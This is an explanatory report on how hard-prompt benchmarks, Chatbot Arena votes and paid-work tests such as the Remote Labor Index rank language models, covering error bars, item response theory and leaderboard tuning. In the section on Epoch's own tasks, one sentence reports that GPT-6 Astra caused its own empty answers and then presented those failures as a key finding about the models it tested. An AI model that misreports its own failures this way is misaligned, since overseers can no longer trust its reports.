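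Repeating the same prompts reduces the uncertainty in a model's score much less than adding new ones. Miller (2024) explains how to calculate margins of error for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) followed Miller's recommendations in *L2-Bench*, which tests how well models design lessons and materials for people learning English. They ran each of 1,000 tasks three times and found that between 85% and 92% of the uncertainty in a model's score came from differences between tasks. Repeat runs cannot reduce that part of the uncertainty.

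Standard methods for calculating confidence intervals can also misstate the uncertainty when a benchmark has only a few hundred prompts, according to a warning cited in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025). The problem is most obvious for perfect scores, where the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored 100% on extremism. If the set has 53 prompts, a model that fails on 5% of such prompts would still get a perfect score about one time in 15.

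GPT-5.5 scored 92.5% on the same set, which corresponds to four failures in 53. The drop from the three perfect scores could be due to chance. If GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were equally safe and disagreed on four prompts, all four disagreements would favour the same model one time in eight. OpenAI says that most of GPT-5.5's declines on these tests are not statistically significant.

### Why hard prompts can separate strong models better

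Small sets make a good case for hard prompts, because each one can reveal more about strong models than an easy prompt does. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, makes this precise. Its simplest version gives every model an ability and every prompt a difficulty, and assumes that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a prompt in place of one of the models. A model whose ability equals the prompt's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Researchers estimate the abilities and difficulties together from a table of which models answered which prompts correctly. A prompt that only weak models fail gets a lower difficulty than one that strong models also fail.

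In this example, two strong models have abilities of 3 and 2. The last column of the table below gives the number of prompts at which the expected gap between their scores equals the 95% margin of error, if the models' errors are unrelated.

| Prompt difficulty | Model with ability 3 | Model with ability 2 | Gap in percentage points | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 88.1% | 7.2 | about 110 |
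| 3 | 50.0% | 26.9% | 23.1 | about 32 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.4 | about 2,000 |

Ranking the two models takes less than a third as many prompts at difficulty 3 as at difficulty 0. Prompts of difficulty 8 are nearly useless because both models almost always fail them. A benchmark builder who wants to rank strong models should therefore look for prompts that those models get right about half the time, rather than the hardest available.

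Many benchmarks have too few such prompts. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) applied item response theory to 11 benchmarks and found that even the hardest questions were fairly easy for the best models of the time. *MMGist* (2026) tested 12 models on 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks that combine images and text. On 49.7% of the questions, the models' average accuracy was above 90%. For 695 other questions, no model gave a correct answer, and a manual check found that 27.8% of these were defective, for example because they had more than one reasonable answer. Keeping only the questions that every model fails could therefore leave a benchmark with a large share of defective ones.

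Under the formula, a model with higher ability has a better chance on every prompt, easy or hard. If the formula is right, no selection of prompts can reverse the expected order of two models, and any reversal is due to chance. Models A and B from the start of this section don't fit the formula, because A is better on ordinary prompts and B is better on hard ones. Describing them requires at least two kinds of ability.

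Sun and colleagues use this one-ability formula to estimate difficulty, which is a little awkward because the reversals they warn about could not happen if the formula were exactly true. They do, however, compare it with versions that allow several abilities. Whether selecting hard prompts changes a ranking therefore depends largely on how well one overall ability explains the differences between the models.

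### Health and teaching tests where the order held

In some cases, one ability seems to be enough to explain how models rank on both the full set of prompts and the hard ones. Edgell and colleagues ranked nine models on all 1,000 tasks in L2-Bench, and again on the 267 tasks on which the top three models had each scored below 80%. Scores fell by 10.6 to 13.5 percentage points, but the order stayed the same.

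This is a stricter test than it may seem, because the rule selected tasks on which the three leading models had done poorly. That should have lowered their scores more than the others', but they lost 12.7 points on average and the other six models lost 12.4.

The 267 hard tasks are among the 1,000, which makes the two rankings more likely to agree. But the scores on the other 733, which can be calculated from the published averages, also give the same order, apart from a virtual tie for sixth place. Most of the nine models were easy to rank because their total scores range widely, from 50.7% to 85.5%. Edgell and colleagues also built all the tasks for the benchmark, so this is weaker evidence about ordinary use than a comparison of hard and random prompts from a log such as WildChat.

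Models also rank in the same order on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, and HealthBench Hard, a subset of its more difficult conversations. This holds for all ten models covered by OpenAI's results for gpt-oss and GPT-5, from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with extended reasoning, although GPT-4o scores 32.0% on HealthBench and 0.0% on the hard version.

The GPT-5.5 card has results for five models that are closer together. Graders mark answers against a list of points that doctors wanted to see, so a long answer has more chances to score. OpenAI now adjusts for this. On HealthBench it deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. The scores are below, with ranks in brackets:

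| Model | HealthBench before adjustment | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 (2) | 57.7 (1) | 34.7 (1) | 46.2 (3) |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 (1) | 50.9 (5) | 25.4 (5) | 39.6 (5) |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 (3) | 56.8 (2) | 34.3 (2) | 45.9 (4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 (5) | 54.0 (4) | 29.1 (4) | 48.1 (2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 (4) | 56.5 (3) | 31.5 (3) | 51.8 (1) |

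Before the adjustment, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 swap the top two places between HealthBench and HealthBench Hard, so the rank correlation across the five models is 0.9. After the adjustment, both benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and the correlation is 1.0.

In HealthBench, adjusting scores for answer length changes the order of models far more than selecting hard prompts does. GPT-5.1's answers average 4,222 characters, so the adjustment lowers its score by 13.3 points and moves it from first place to last. The correlation between the rankings before and after the adjustment is exactly zero. In L2-Bench, too, a length penalty moved GPT-5.4 from second to fourth, while selecting hard tasks left the order unchanged. A buyer who compares two leaderboards should check how each treats long answers before attributing a disagreement to the difficulty of the prompts.

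The order of models can also depend on what the prompts are for. In *HealthBench Professional* (2026), Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues cover three things that clinicians use ChatGPT for: advice on patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Doctors wrote the conversations, and the team chose 525 of them for quality, representativeness and difficulty for OpenAI's latest models. HealthBench Professional is thus also a hard-prompt benchmark, but its rank correlation with HealthBench across the five models is only 0.2. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 come first and second on HealthBench Professional but third and fourth on HealthBench.

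That figure is fragile because it is based on only five models. The GPT-6 Astra card compares a newer group of five models, which shares only GPT-5.5 with the first group. In the newer group, the correlation between HealthBench and HealthBench Professional is about 0.87, and HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Professional rank the models identically. The newer group's scores span only 2.5 points on HealthBench, compared with 12.9 points on HealthBench Professional.

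OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional for tracking progress among the best models. It believes HealthBench is close to the point where noise hides further gains. *InclusionMed* offers some independent support. It ran eight models on both benchmarks, then kept HealthBench Professional and dropped HealthBench because it didn't distinguish the models well enough. OpenAI also says improvements on HealthBench Professional have been "much more predictive" of improvements on its internal tests, but it gives no figures, and a benchmark that predicts other test results may not predict how well a model serves clinicians at work.

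## Do hard-prompt capability rankings match what users prefer?

In 2024, the Arena-Hard-Auto and WildBench papers each compared their benchmark's model rankings with rankings from user votes on Chatbot Arena, and both found close agreement. The models are long out of date, but researchers still cite the results as evidence that a few hundred hard prompts can stand in for thousands of votes. The level of agreement depended on which Arena ranking the papers used.

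### The 2024 validation studies

Li and colleagues compared Arena-Hard-Auto's ranking of 20 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to small open models such as Starling-LM-7B, with Arena's April 2024 ranking for English prompts. Spearman's rho was 0.932 and Kendall's tau was 0.80. If there were no ties, 171 of the 190 pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings. Separability was 87.4%, slightly better than Arena's 85.8%. Testing a model on Arena-Hard-Auto cost about $20, whereas ranking one on Arena took more than 10,000 user prompts.

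Rank correlation treats a lead that could be due to chance the same as any other lead, so Li and colleagues added a measure called agreement with confidence. A pair of models scores 1 if both rankings clearly separate them in the same order, −1 if both do so in opposite orders, and 0 if either ranking doesn't clearly separate them. The average for Arena-Hard-Auto was 90.9%. Arena separates only 85.8% of the 190 pairs and the rest would score 0, so an average over all pairs couldn't exceed 85.8%. The published figure probably leaves out some of the unclear pairs, which makes it a measure of how well the benchmark does on the clear ones.

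MT-Bench, an older test of 80 handwritten tasks, shows why rank correlation isn't enough to judge a benchmark. Its rho was high, at 0.899, but it separated only 22.6% of model pairs, and its agreement with confidence was 26.6%.

A third measure, the Brier score, rewards a benchmark for being confident when it is right and penalises it for being confident when it is wrong. Li and colleagues resampled each benchmark's results 100 times to estimate the probability that one model is better than another. The Brier score is the average over all pairs of

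(probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if Arena ranks that model higher and 0 if it doesn't. A 90% prediction adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, and a benchmark that always gave 50% would score 0.25. Arena-Hard-Auto scored 0.069 (lower is better) and MT-Bench 0.09.

The abstract of the same paper gives a much higher figure, a "98.6% correlation with human preference rankings". This comes from a later comparison in which Li and colleagues switched the reference to Arena's ranking on hard English prompts and adjusted both rankings for style.

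Style control, as they call the adjustment, is meant to offset the tendency of voters and judges to favour long, heavily formatted answers. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B + style effect)).

The style effect depends on how the two answers differ in length and in their use of headings, bold type and lists. The length difference is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), so a 20-token gap counts for far more between answers of 40 and 20 tokens than between answers of 520 and 500. The resulting scores estimate which model people would prefer if every answer had the same style.

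| Arena ranking used as the reference | Style control on Arena-Hard-Auto | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Agreement with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All English prompts | No | 0.932 | 0.800 | 90.9% |
| Hard English prompts | No | 0.967 | 0.874 | 98.6% |
| Hard English prompts, with style control | No | 0.949 | 0.853 | 94.4% |
| Hard English prompts, with style control | Yes | 0.986 | 0.937 | 98.6% |

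The first row is the relevant one for readers who want to know what users prefer across all their prompts. Arena picks its hard prompts by the same seven qualities that Li and colleagues used to build the benchmark, so the other rows compare two similarly selected sets of prompts.

Style control removes an easy way to raise a score. When Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B to explain things in as much detail as possible, its Arena-Hard-Auto score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the same instruction lowered the score from 41.7 to 39.8. But some users want a detailed answer, and for them the adjustment discounts part of what they value.

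WildBench's best-known result has similar limitations. Lin and colleagues reported a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with Arena for "top-ranking models". Pearson's correlation compares the scores themselves, and it reaches 1 when they lie on a straight line. The result covers six of the 14 models, and the Arena scores were again those for hard English prompts. Lin and colleagues defend using these scores because both projects aim to test models on challenging tasks from real users. That is reasonable, but it makes the result a poor guide to easier requests.

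A correlation across six models is also sensitive to which models are included. The published scores reproduce the 0.98 if the six are GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama-3-8B. Adding Qwen1.5-72B, which was one Arena point behind Llama-3-8B, lowers the correlation to 0.91.

The results for all 14 models are more reliable. WildBench's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.978 with Arena's and put 87 of the 91 pairs in the same order. But AlpacaEval, which has many simple instructions, reached 0.960 on the same models, nearly matching Arena-Hard-Auto's 0.965. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to the tiny Gemma-2B, and most sensible tests will rank models that different in roughly the right order.

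### Hard and random prompts from the same log

Li and colleagues also tested this more directly by comparing 250 hard prompts from WildChat (the Wild-Hard-Auto set) with 250 random prompts from the same log. They used GPT-4 Turbo to judge models' answers to each set, then compared the resulting rankings with Arena's. They repeated this with Arena's own prompts, comparing Arena-Hard-Auto with two random samples of 500.

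| Prompts | Spearman's rho with Arena | Separability | Agreement with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hard prompts from WildChat | 0.915 | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| 250 random prompts from WildChat | 0.455 | 75.6% | 36.4% |
| 500 hard prompts from Arena | 0.947 | 80.5% | 84.2% |
| 500 random prompts from Arena, first sample | 0.647 | 74.7% | 57.5% |
| 500 random prompts from Arena, second sample | 0.725 | 76.3% | 66.1% |

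This is good evidence that hard prompts are a cheap way to rank models. A developer who can afford only a few hundred prompts and wants to predict Arena's ranking should choose hard ones. The result also isn't circular in the way that the 0.986 is. In a sample of 75,000 Arena prompts, only 17.9% had at least six of the seven qualities, so a ranking from all of Arena's English prompts depends mostly on votes about easier ones.

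Part of the advantage comes from hard prompts producing larger gaps between models. Li and colleagues drew 50 prompts at each quality score from 0 to 7 and compared three pairs of models, including Claude 3 Sonnet with Claude 3 Haiku. Answers to higher-scoring prompts separated the models in each pair more clearly.

Random samples of this size are too noisy to show that random traffic is a worse guide to average use. With 250 prompts, the margin of error on the win rate between two evenly matched models is about six percentage points, and even the two random samples of 500 Arena prompts gave noticeably different correlations. As a random sample grows, its ranking approaches the ranking over the whole log it came from. A hard set matches that ranking only if the models keep the same order on easy prompts.

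But sample size can't fully explain the low correlation with Arena. The random WildChat prompts separated 75.6% of the pairs, so most of the gaps between models were larger than chance would normally produce. In a substantial minority of those pairs, the order of the two models was the reverse of Arena's. One possible reason is that WildChat users ask for different things from Arena users. If so, the random sample could be the better guide to what WildChat users need, despite its low correlation with Arena.

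GPT-4 Turbo may also judge answers to easy prompts differently from how people do. This probably plays a part, because the random Arena prompts did poorly too, even though Arena's ranking comes from people's votes on such prompts. Users didn't judge the answers to the random sample in this experiment, so we don't know how they would have ranked the models.

The choice of judge affects how closely the results match Arena. On the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard-Auto, the correlation with Arena (rho) was 0.952 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, 0.770 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.705 with Llama-3-70B. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the hard prompts thus matched Arena no better than the second random sample did with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

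### Weaker agreement since 2024

Later studies find that the benchmarks match Arena less well than their builders reported. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) ranked 23 newer models and found a weaker match for every benchmark of this type that it examined. Arena-Hard-Auto's rho with Arena's style-controlled ranking was 0.905 or 0.946, depending on whether the researchers averaged its ranking with the one from IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. The style-controlled version of Arena-Hard-Auto, which had done best in 2024, did slightly worse (0.882 or 0.936).

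*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports a much steeper fall. It examines scoring in which a judge compares every model with one fixed opponent, as in Arena-Hard-Auto. With opponents such as o1, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kendall's tau with Arena averaged 0.48, compared with 0.80 in the 2024 study, so about three in four pairs of models were in the same order, down from nine in ten. These rankings agreed closely (a tau of 0.90) with one in which the judge compared all the models with each other, so the choice of opponent was probably not the main problem. The fall may be partly because the models were more similar, which makes them harder for any test to rank.

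Benchmarks of different skills can disagree even more. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a test of longer conversations in European languages, compared its ranking of five models with four other rankings. Kendall's tau was 0.60 with Arena, 0.40 with GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), 0.20 with Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) and 0.00 with BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find on the web). A random order of five models would reach 0.60 or more about 12% of the time, so these figures are only suggestive, but they are consistent with a conversation test having more in common with Arena than with specialised exams.

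### What Arena's voters reward

A benchmark that matched Arena perfectly would also share Arena's faults as a guide to ordinary use. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned software development or AI, which suggests that Arena attracts an unusual group of users. About 1,000 others were just greetings. The answers to these hardly differed, but voters still picked a winner 79% of the time, compared with 72.5% across the whole dataset. Arena had tried to limit this problem in 2024 by counting no more than 25 copies of its most common prompts, which removed 8.6% of the votes.

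Voters sometimes misjudge whether an answer is correct. Jung and colleagues used two language models to check answers to maths questions, and kept 2,143 cases where the checkers agreed. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one 74% of the time. Some of their mistakes involved discounts and taxes, where a wrong answer could cost a user money. When both answers were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, apparently because they liked one explanation better. Such votes are good evidence of what people like to read, but someone choosing a model for calculations should check its accuracy separately.

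Jung and colleagues also ranked the models on each of 53 topics and compared these rankings with the overall one. Spearman's rho was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was 0.60 for data processing and analysis, 0.70 for building web pages, and 0.76 for simple queries and quick facts. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

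The figure for simple queries is especially relevant because hard-prompt benchmarks leave them out. If models rank somewhat differently on quick facts even when the same people vote, a few hundred technical problems are unlikely to predict that ranking. Some of the difference is surely noise, because splitting the votes among 53 topics leaves fewer votes for each pair of models in each topic.

### Tuning models for the leaderboard

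Developers can also adapt a model to Arena's voters. In April 2025 Arena said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised for human preference without making this clear enough. Willison (2025) reproduces the statement and quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that it was "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be "way at the top". The version Meta released lacked this tuning and ranked lower, so a user who chose Maverick for its original ranking would have got a different model.

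*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a more general problem: a developer that tests many versions of a model on Arena and publishes only the best can benefit from luck. The researchers, many of them at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, found that Meta tested 27 unreleased models there in the run-up to Llama 4. To show the effect of luck, they entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it also means that a model can gain or lose four places by chance.

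The two sides disagree more sharply about how much a developer can gain this way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* uses simulations to estimate a gain of roughly 50 to 100 points from testing 10 to 20 versions. The technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the researchers chose the width of the bell curve from which the simulation draws scores, and that this width determines the result. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

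A rough calculation supports Arena's claim about the size of the luck effect. With 3,000 evenly split votes, the standard error of a score (the typical size of a chance error) is about six points. The luckiest of 50 identical models would on average score about 14 points too high, or a little over two standard errors.

But the versions a developer tests usually differ, so choosing among them also favours the one that best suits Arena's voters. That advantage does not fade with more votes. Arena considers this selection a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the incentive to manipulate the rankings. How much this advantage matters depends on whether Arena's voters want the same things as a model's eventual users. Arena has since said that if a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, it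 will mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports an experiment on Arena-Hard-Auto, a hard-prompt benchmark. The team trained three copies of a small Cohere model on data with different shares of Arena conversations. The copy trained without any Arena conversations won 23.5% of its comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9% with the largest share of Arena data.

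Arena objects that this experiment involved no human votes, so it can't show that a model would gain as much on Arena itself. It does show that training on similar prompts can greatly raise a model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto. It is less clear whether such training also helps ordinary users. Training on real conversations could well make a model better at conversation, which a multiple-choice test would not measure.

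Arena's mix of prompts also changes over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that Arena has retired keeps a score based on the older mix, so its ranking against newer models may be wrong even if every vote was sincere.

### Harder prompts with the same voters

Arena's categories show more cleanly how difficulty affects a ranking, because people judge the answers in every category. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) used Llama-3-70B to label over a million prompts and made a separate ranking from the 20% or so that had at least six of the seven qualities. Llama-3-8B was level with an early GPT-4 on English prompts in general but fell well behind on the hard ones, where Claude 3 Opus also overtook Llama-3-70B. Users with simple requests had thus found a small,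 cheap model about as good as the early GPT-4, which the hard ranking would not have shown.

By November 2025, the hard category covered about a third of prompts, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. That month the platform added a stricter Expert category, which covered 5.5% of prompts. In December, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models on general and expert prompts, with style control. Claude Opus 4.5 trailed Grok 4.1 by 1,460 to 1,465 on general prompts but led by 1,545 to 1,440 on expert ones. On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of being preferred, so voters would prefer Opus to Grok about 49% of the time on general prompts and 65% on expert ones.

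LMArena presents this as proof that expert prompts are better at telling the best models apart, which is true for specialists. For someone with ordinary questions, the near tie is the more accurate description, and price or speed would be a better reason to choose between the two models.

Models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while the others lost 9. There were large exceptions, such as Opus 4.5, which gained 85 points without extended reasoning and 52 with it. Still, a benchmark of expert-level prompts will tend to favour reasoning models more than general users do.

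Avelar Menendez and colleagues estimated how ten models from 2025 rank on different kinds of Arena prompt. Grok-4 came last for complex, practical coding tasks but first for creative tasks, while Qwen-Max came second for the coding tasks and ninth for the creative ones. The confidence interval for each of Grok-4's ranks contained only that rank, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The estimates assume that each quality of a prompt, such as creativity or complexity, shifts a model's score by a fixed amount regardless of the prompt's other qualities.

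Most differences in these rankings are much less certain. On prompts whose only label was problem-solving, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh, but the 95% intervals for their ranks ran from first to eighth and from first to ninth, respectively. For eight of the ten models, the interval included first place.

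## Do hard-prompt capability rankings match results in real work?

Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for the answer they like better, and nobody checks afterwards whether it was useful. Paid work gives a stricter reference ranking, because a client either accepts the finished job or sends it back. Models that do much better on hard benchmarks also finish more real work. But the benchmarks are a weak guide to which of two similar models will do better, and an even weaker guide to how much work either can finish.

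### Benchmark scores and freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes closest to a reference ranking for paid work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells data and tests to AI developers, built it from jobs that freelancers had completed. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork. From 550 projects, the team kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. They include 3D models, floor plans, animations, audio editing and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and half cost the client more than $200.

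The RLI tests agents, models that can use software and work through many steps on their own. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the whole deliverable. Three human evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

This is still a test, and its projects are not a random sample of freelance work. They cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and exclude work that involves talking to the client or waiting months for results. Scale AI also reports that its evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but chance alone would produce about the same agreement because almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time.

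For the benchmark side of the comparison, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single ability score for each model, much as item response theory does with answers to many prompts. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The ECI summarizes performance on hard tests because Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that are not yet saturated. Since it combines many benchmarks, it is less noisy than any single set of a few hundred prompts.

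Eleven models had scores on both by summer 2026. The table shows their ranks in brackets and project counts calculated from the percentages.

| Model | ECI | RLI automation rate | Projects accepted, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (1) | 15.8% (1) | 38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 (2) | 6.3% (3) | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 (3) | 8.3% (2) | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 (4) | 4.2% (4) | 10 |
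| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 (5) | 2.5% (6) | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 (6) | 1.3% (10) | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 (7) | 1.7% (9) | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 (8) | 3.8% (5) | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 (9) | 2.1% (7) | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 146.9 (10) | 2.1% (7) | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 145.8 (11) | 0.8% (11) | 2 |

Spearman's rho between the two rankings is 0.82. The rankings agree on the order of 45 of the 55 pairs of models and disagree on nine. The remaining pair, Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, tie on the RLI. Fewer than one in 200 random orders would match this well, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance.

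But most of the correlation comes from the four strongest models. Among the seven with an ECI below 154, rho is only 0.31, and a random order would do at least as well about a quarter of the time. These seven finished between two and nine projects each, so one or two lucky results could move a model several places. Gemini 3 Pro comes sixth on the ECI and tenth on the RLI, while Opus 4.5 comes eighth and fifth. This difference could be due to chance, since two equally good models with 12 successes between them, on different projects, would have a split at least as uneven as nine to three about one time in seven.

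The agents in the table did not all work under the same conditions. The older ones mostly had a limit of $30 per project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the three newest (GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5) had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each deliverable until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Their limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Three of the four models with the highest ECI scores therefore also had the most help. Rho for the other eight models is 0.54.

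The two rankings may not be fully independent either. Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks includes an entry, *Remote Labor Index*, that republishes the RLI results. If these results also feed into the ECI, they would raise the correlation slightly. The effect can't be large, since the ECI draws on many other tests. Epoch AI has found that these tests mostly rank models in similar orders.

### The lead of Claude Fable 5.2

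The newest results show a much clearer gap. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents Fable 5.2 as a model for the hardest technical problems. The model scores 41.3% on the RLI, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1, according to the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. With 240 projects, the margin of error is about six percentage points for Fable 5.2 and five for Astra, so chance can't explain Fable 5.2's lead, but Opus 5.5 and Astra are only one project apart.

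Fable 5.2 was also clearly ahead on the ECI that month, at 174 to Astra's 169. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Opus 5.5 and Astra shared first place, with Fable 5.1 below them at 166. Adding these four models to the table raises rho to 0.93 if we ignore the difference in dates, but this is largely because all four beat every older model on both lists.

The size of a model's lead in real work is harder to predict than its direction. A lead of five ECI points came with about twice as many finished projects. Epoch AI warns that equal gains on the ECI may not bring equal gains in other things we care about.

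A rough forecast from ECI scores can be far off. Fable 5 scores 12.5 ECI points above GPT-5, and its odds of having a project accepted (38 successes to 202 failures) are about 11 times as high, or about 21% higher for each point. If the same pattern held above Fable 5, Astra, with an ECI score of 169, would have an automation rate of 40%, nearly twice its actual rate.

Some of that error may come from the ECI, because Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results arrive. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported a score of 166 for Astra when it was still in first place. That score gives a forecast of 27%, which is closer but still too high. Some of the remaining error probably comes from GPT-5's weaker working conditions, which make the improvement from GPT-5 to Fable 5 look too steep.

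Anthropic's table also shows how single benchmarks compare with the RLI for the four newest models:

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 | Rho with RLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% | 17.9% | |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8% | 32.4% | 1.0 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 31.4% | 1.0 |
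| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9% | 62.3% | 65.5% | 56.3% | 0.8 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research) | 74.6% | 58.7% | 68.1% | 52.6% | 0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 74.2% | 67.7% | 57.2% | 65.6% | 0.8 |
| OSWorld 2.1 (using a computer) | 89.3% | 87.2% | 79.5% | 83.5% | 0.8 |
| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work) | 66.1% | 61.2% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 0.4 |

All seven benchmarks correctly put Fable 5.2 first, but four models are too few to say which benchmark is the best guide, because a random order would reach 0.8 one time in six. Still, it is a little surprising that AA-Briefcase matches the RLI least well, since it is meant to test knowledge work. Its ranking also changes with the scoring method. Fable 5.2 leads when graders use a list of requirements, but Opus 5.5 leads by 1,800 to 1,785 on Elo ratings from head-to-head comparisons.

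Anthropic decides which results to publish about its own models, so independent tests deserve more weight. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 professional tasks with checkable outcomes. Opus 5.5 completed 43.4% and Astra 42.6%, again a difference of one task. The two models perform about equally well on both tests, but their pass rates here are twice as high as on the RLI, so neither test's pass rates measure the share of a company's work that the models could do.

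Gemini 4 Carbon came first on the same test with 45.9%, and the model in sixth place scored 41%. That gap of about five percentage points, or six tasks, is smaller than the margin of error on each score, which is about nine points.

### Testing models on a research group's own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standards they apply to employees. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Both were also near the top of the ECI, so the result roughly fits the benchmark ranking, though 11 tasks are too few to rank models that are close together.

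The models did much worse in absolute terms. Hong and colleagues would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes. In a pilot experiment, Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered chart.

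In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others. None of the six, which included the top two on the ECI, met the standard for employees. Ranking first on the benchmarks therefore did not mean that a model could take over any of these tasks without supervision.

But these tasks were selected in the same way as the prompts in a hard-prompt benchmark. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step. An evaluator who drops each task once a model can do it will keep finding that models fail every remaining task, however much work the models have taken over. The October result is good evidence about the remaining tasks, but it understates how much of Epoch's work models can already do.

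### Why high scores don't always mean usable work

A client usually needs every part of a job to be right, whereas many benchmarks give partial credit. Suppose a project has ten requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65% per requirement, it would meet all ten in only 1.3% of projects. Raising the rate from 85.5% to 91.5% would roughly double the share of projects it completes, from 21% to 41%. Real mistakes are not independent, but the example shows how a modest lead on benchmarks could become a lead as large as Fable 5.2's on the RLI.

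Partial credit can also change how models rank. A model that completes half its projects perfectly and meets 30% of the requirements on the others averages 65%. A model that meets 65% of the requirements on every project gets the same average but completes none. This happened on a small scale in *Agents' Last Exam*, where Astra has the higher average score (73.1% to 71.6%) but Opus 5.5 completed one more task.

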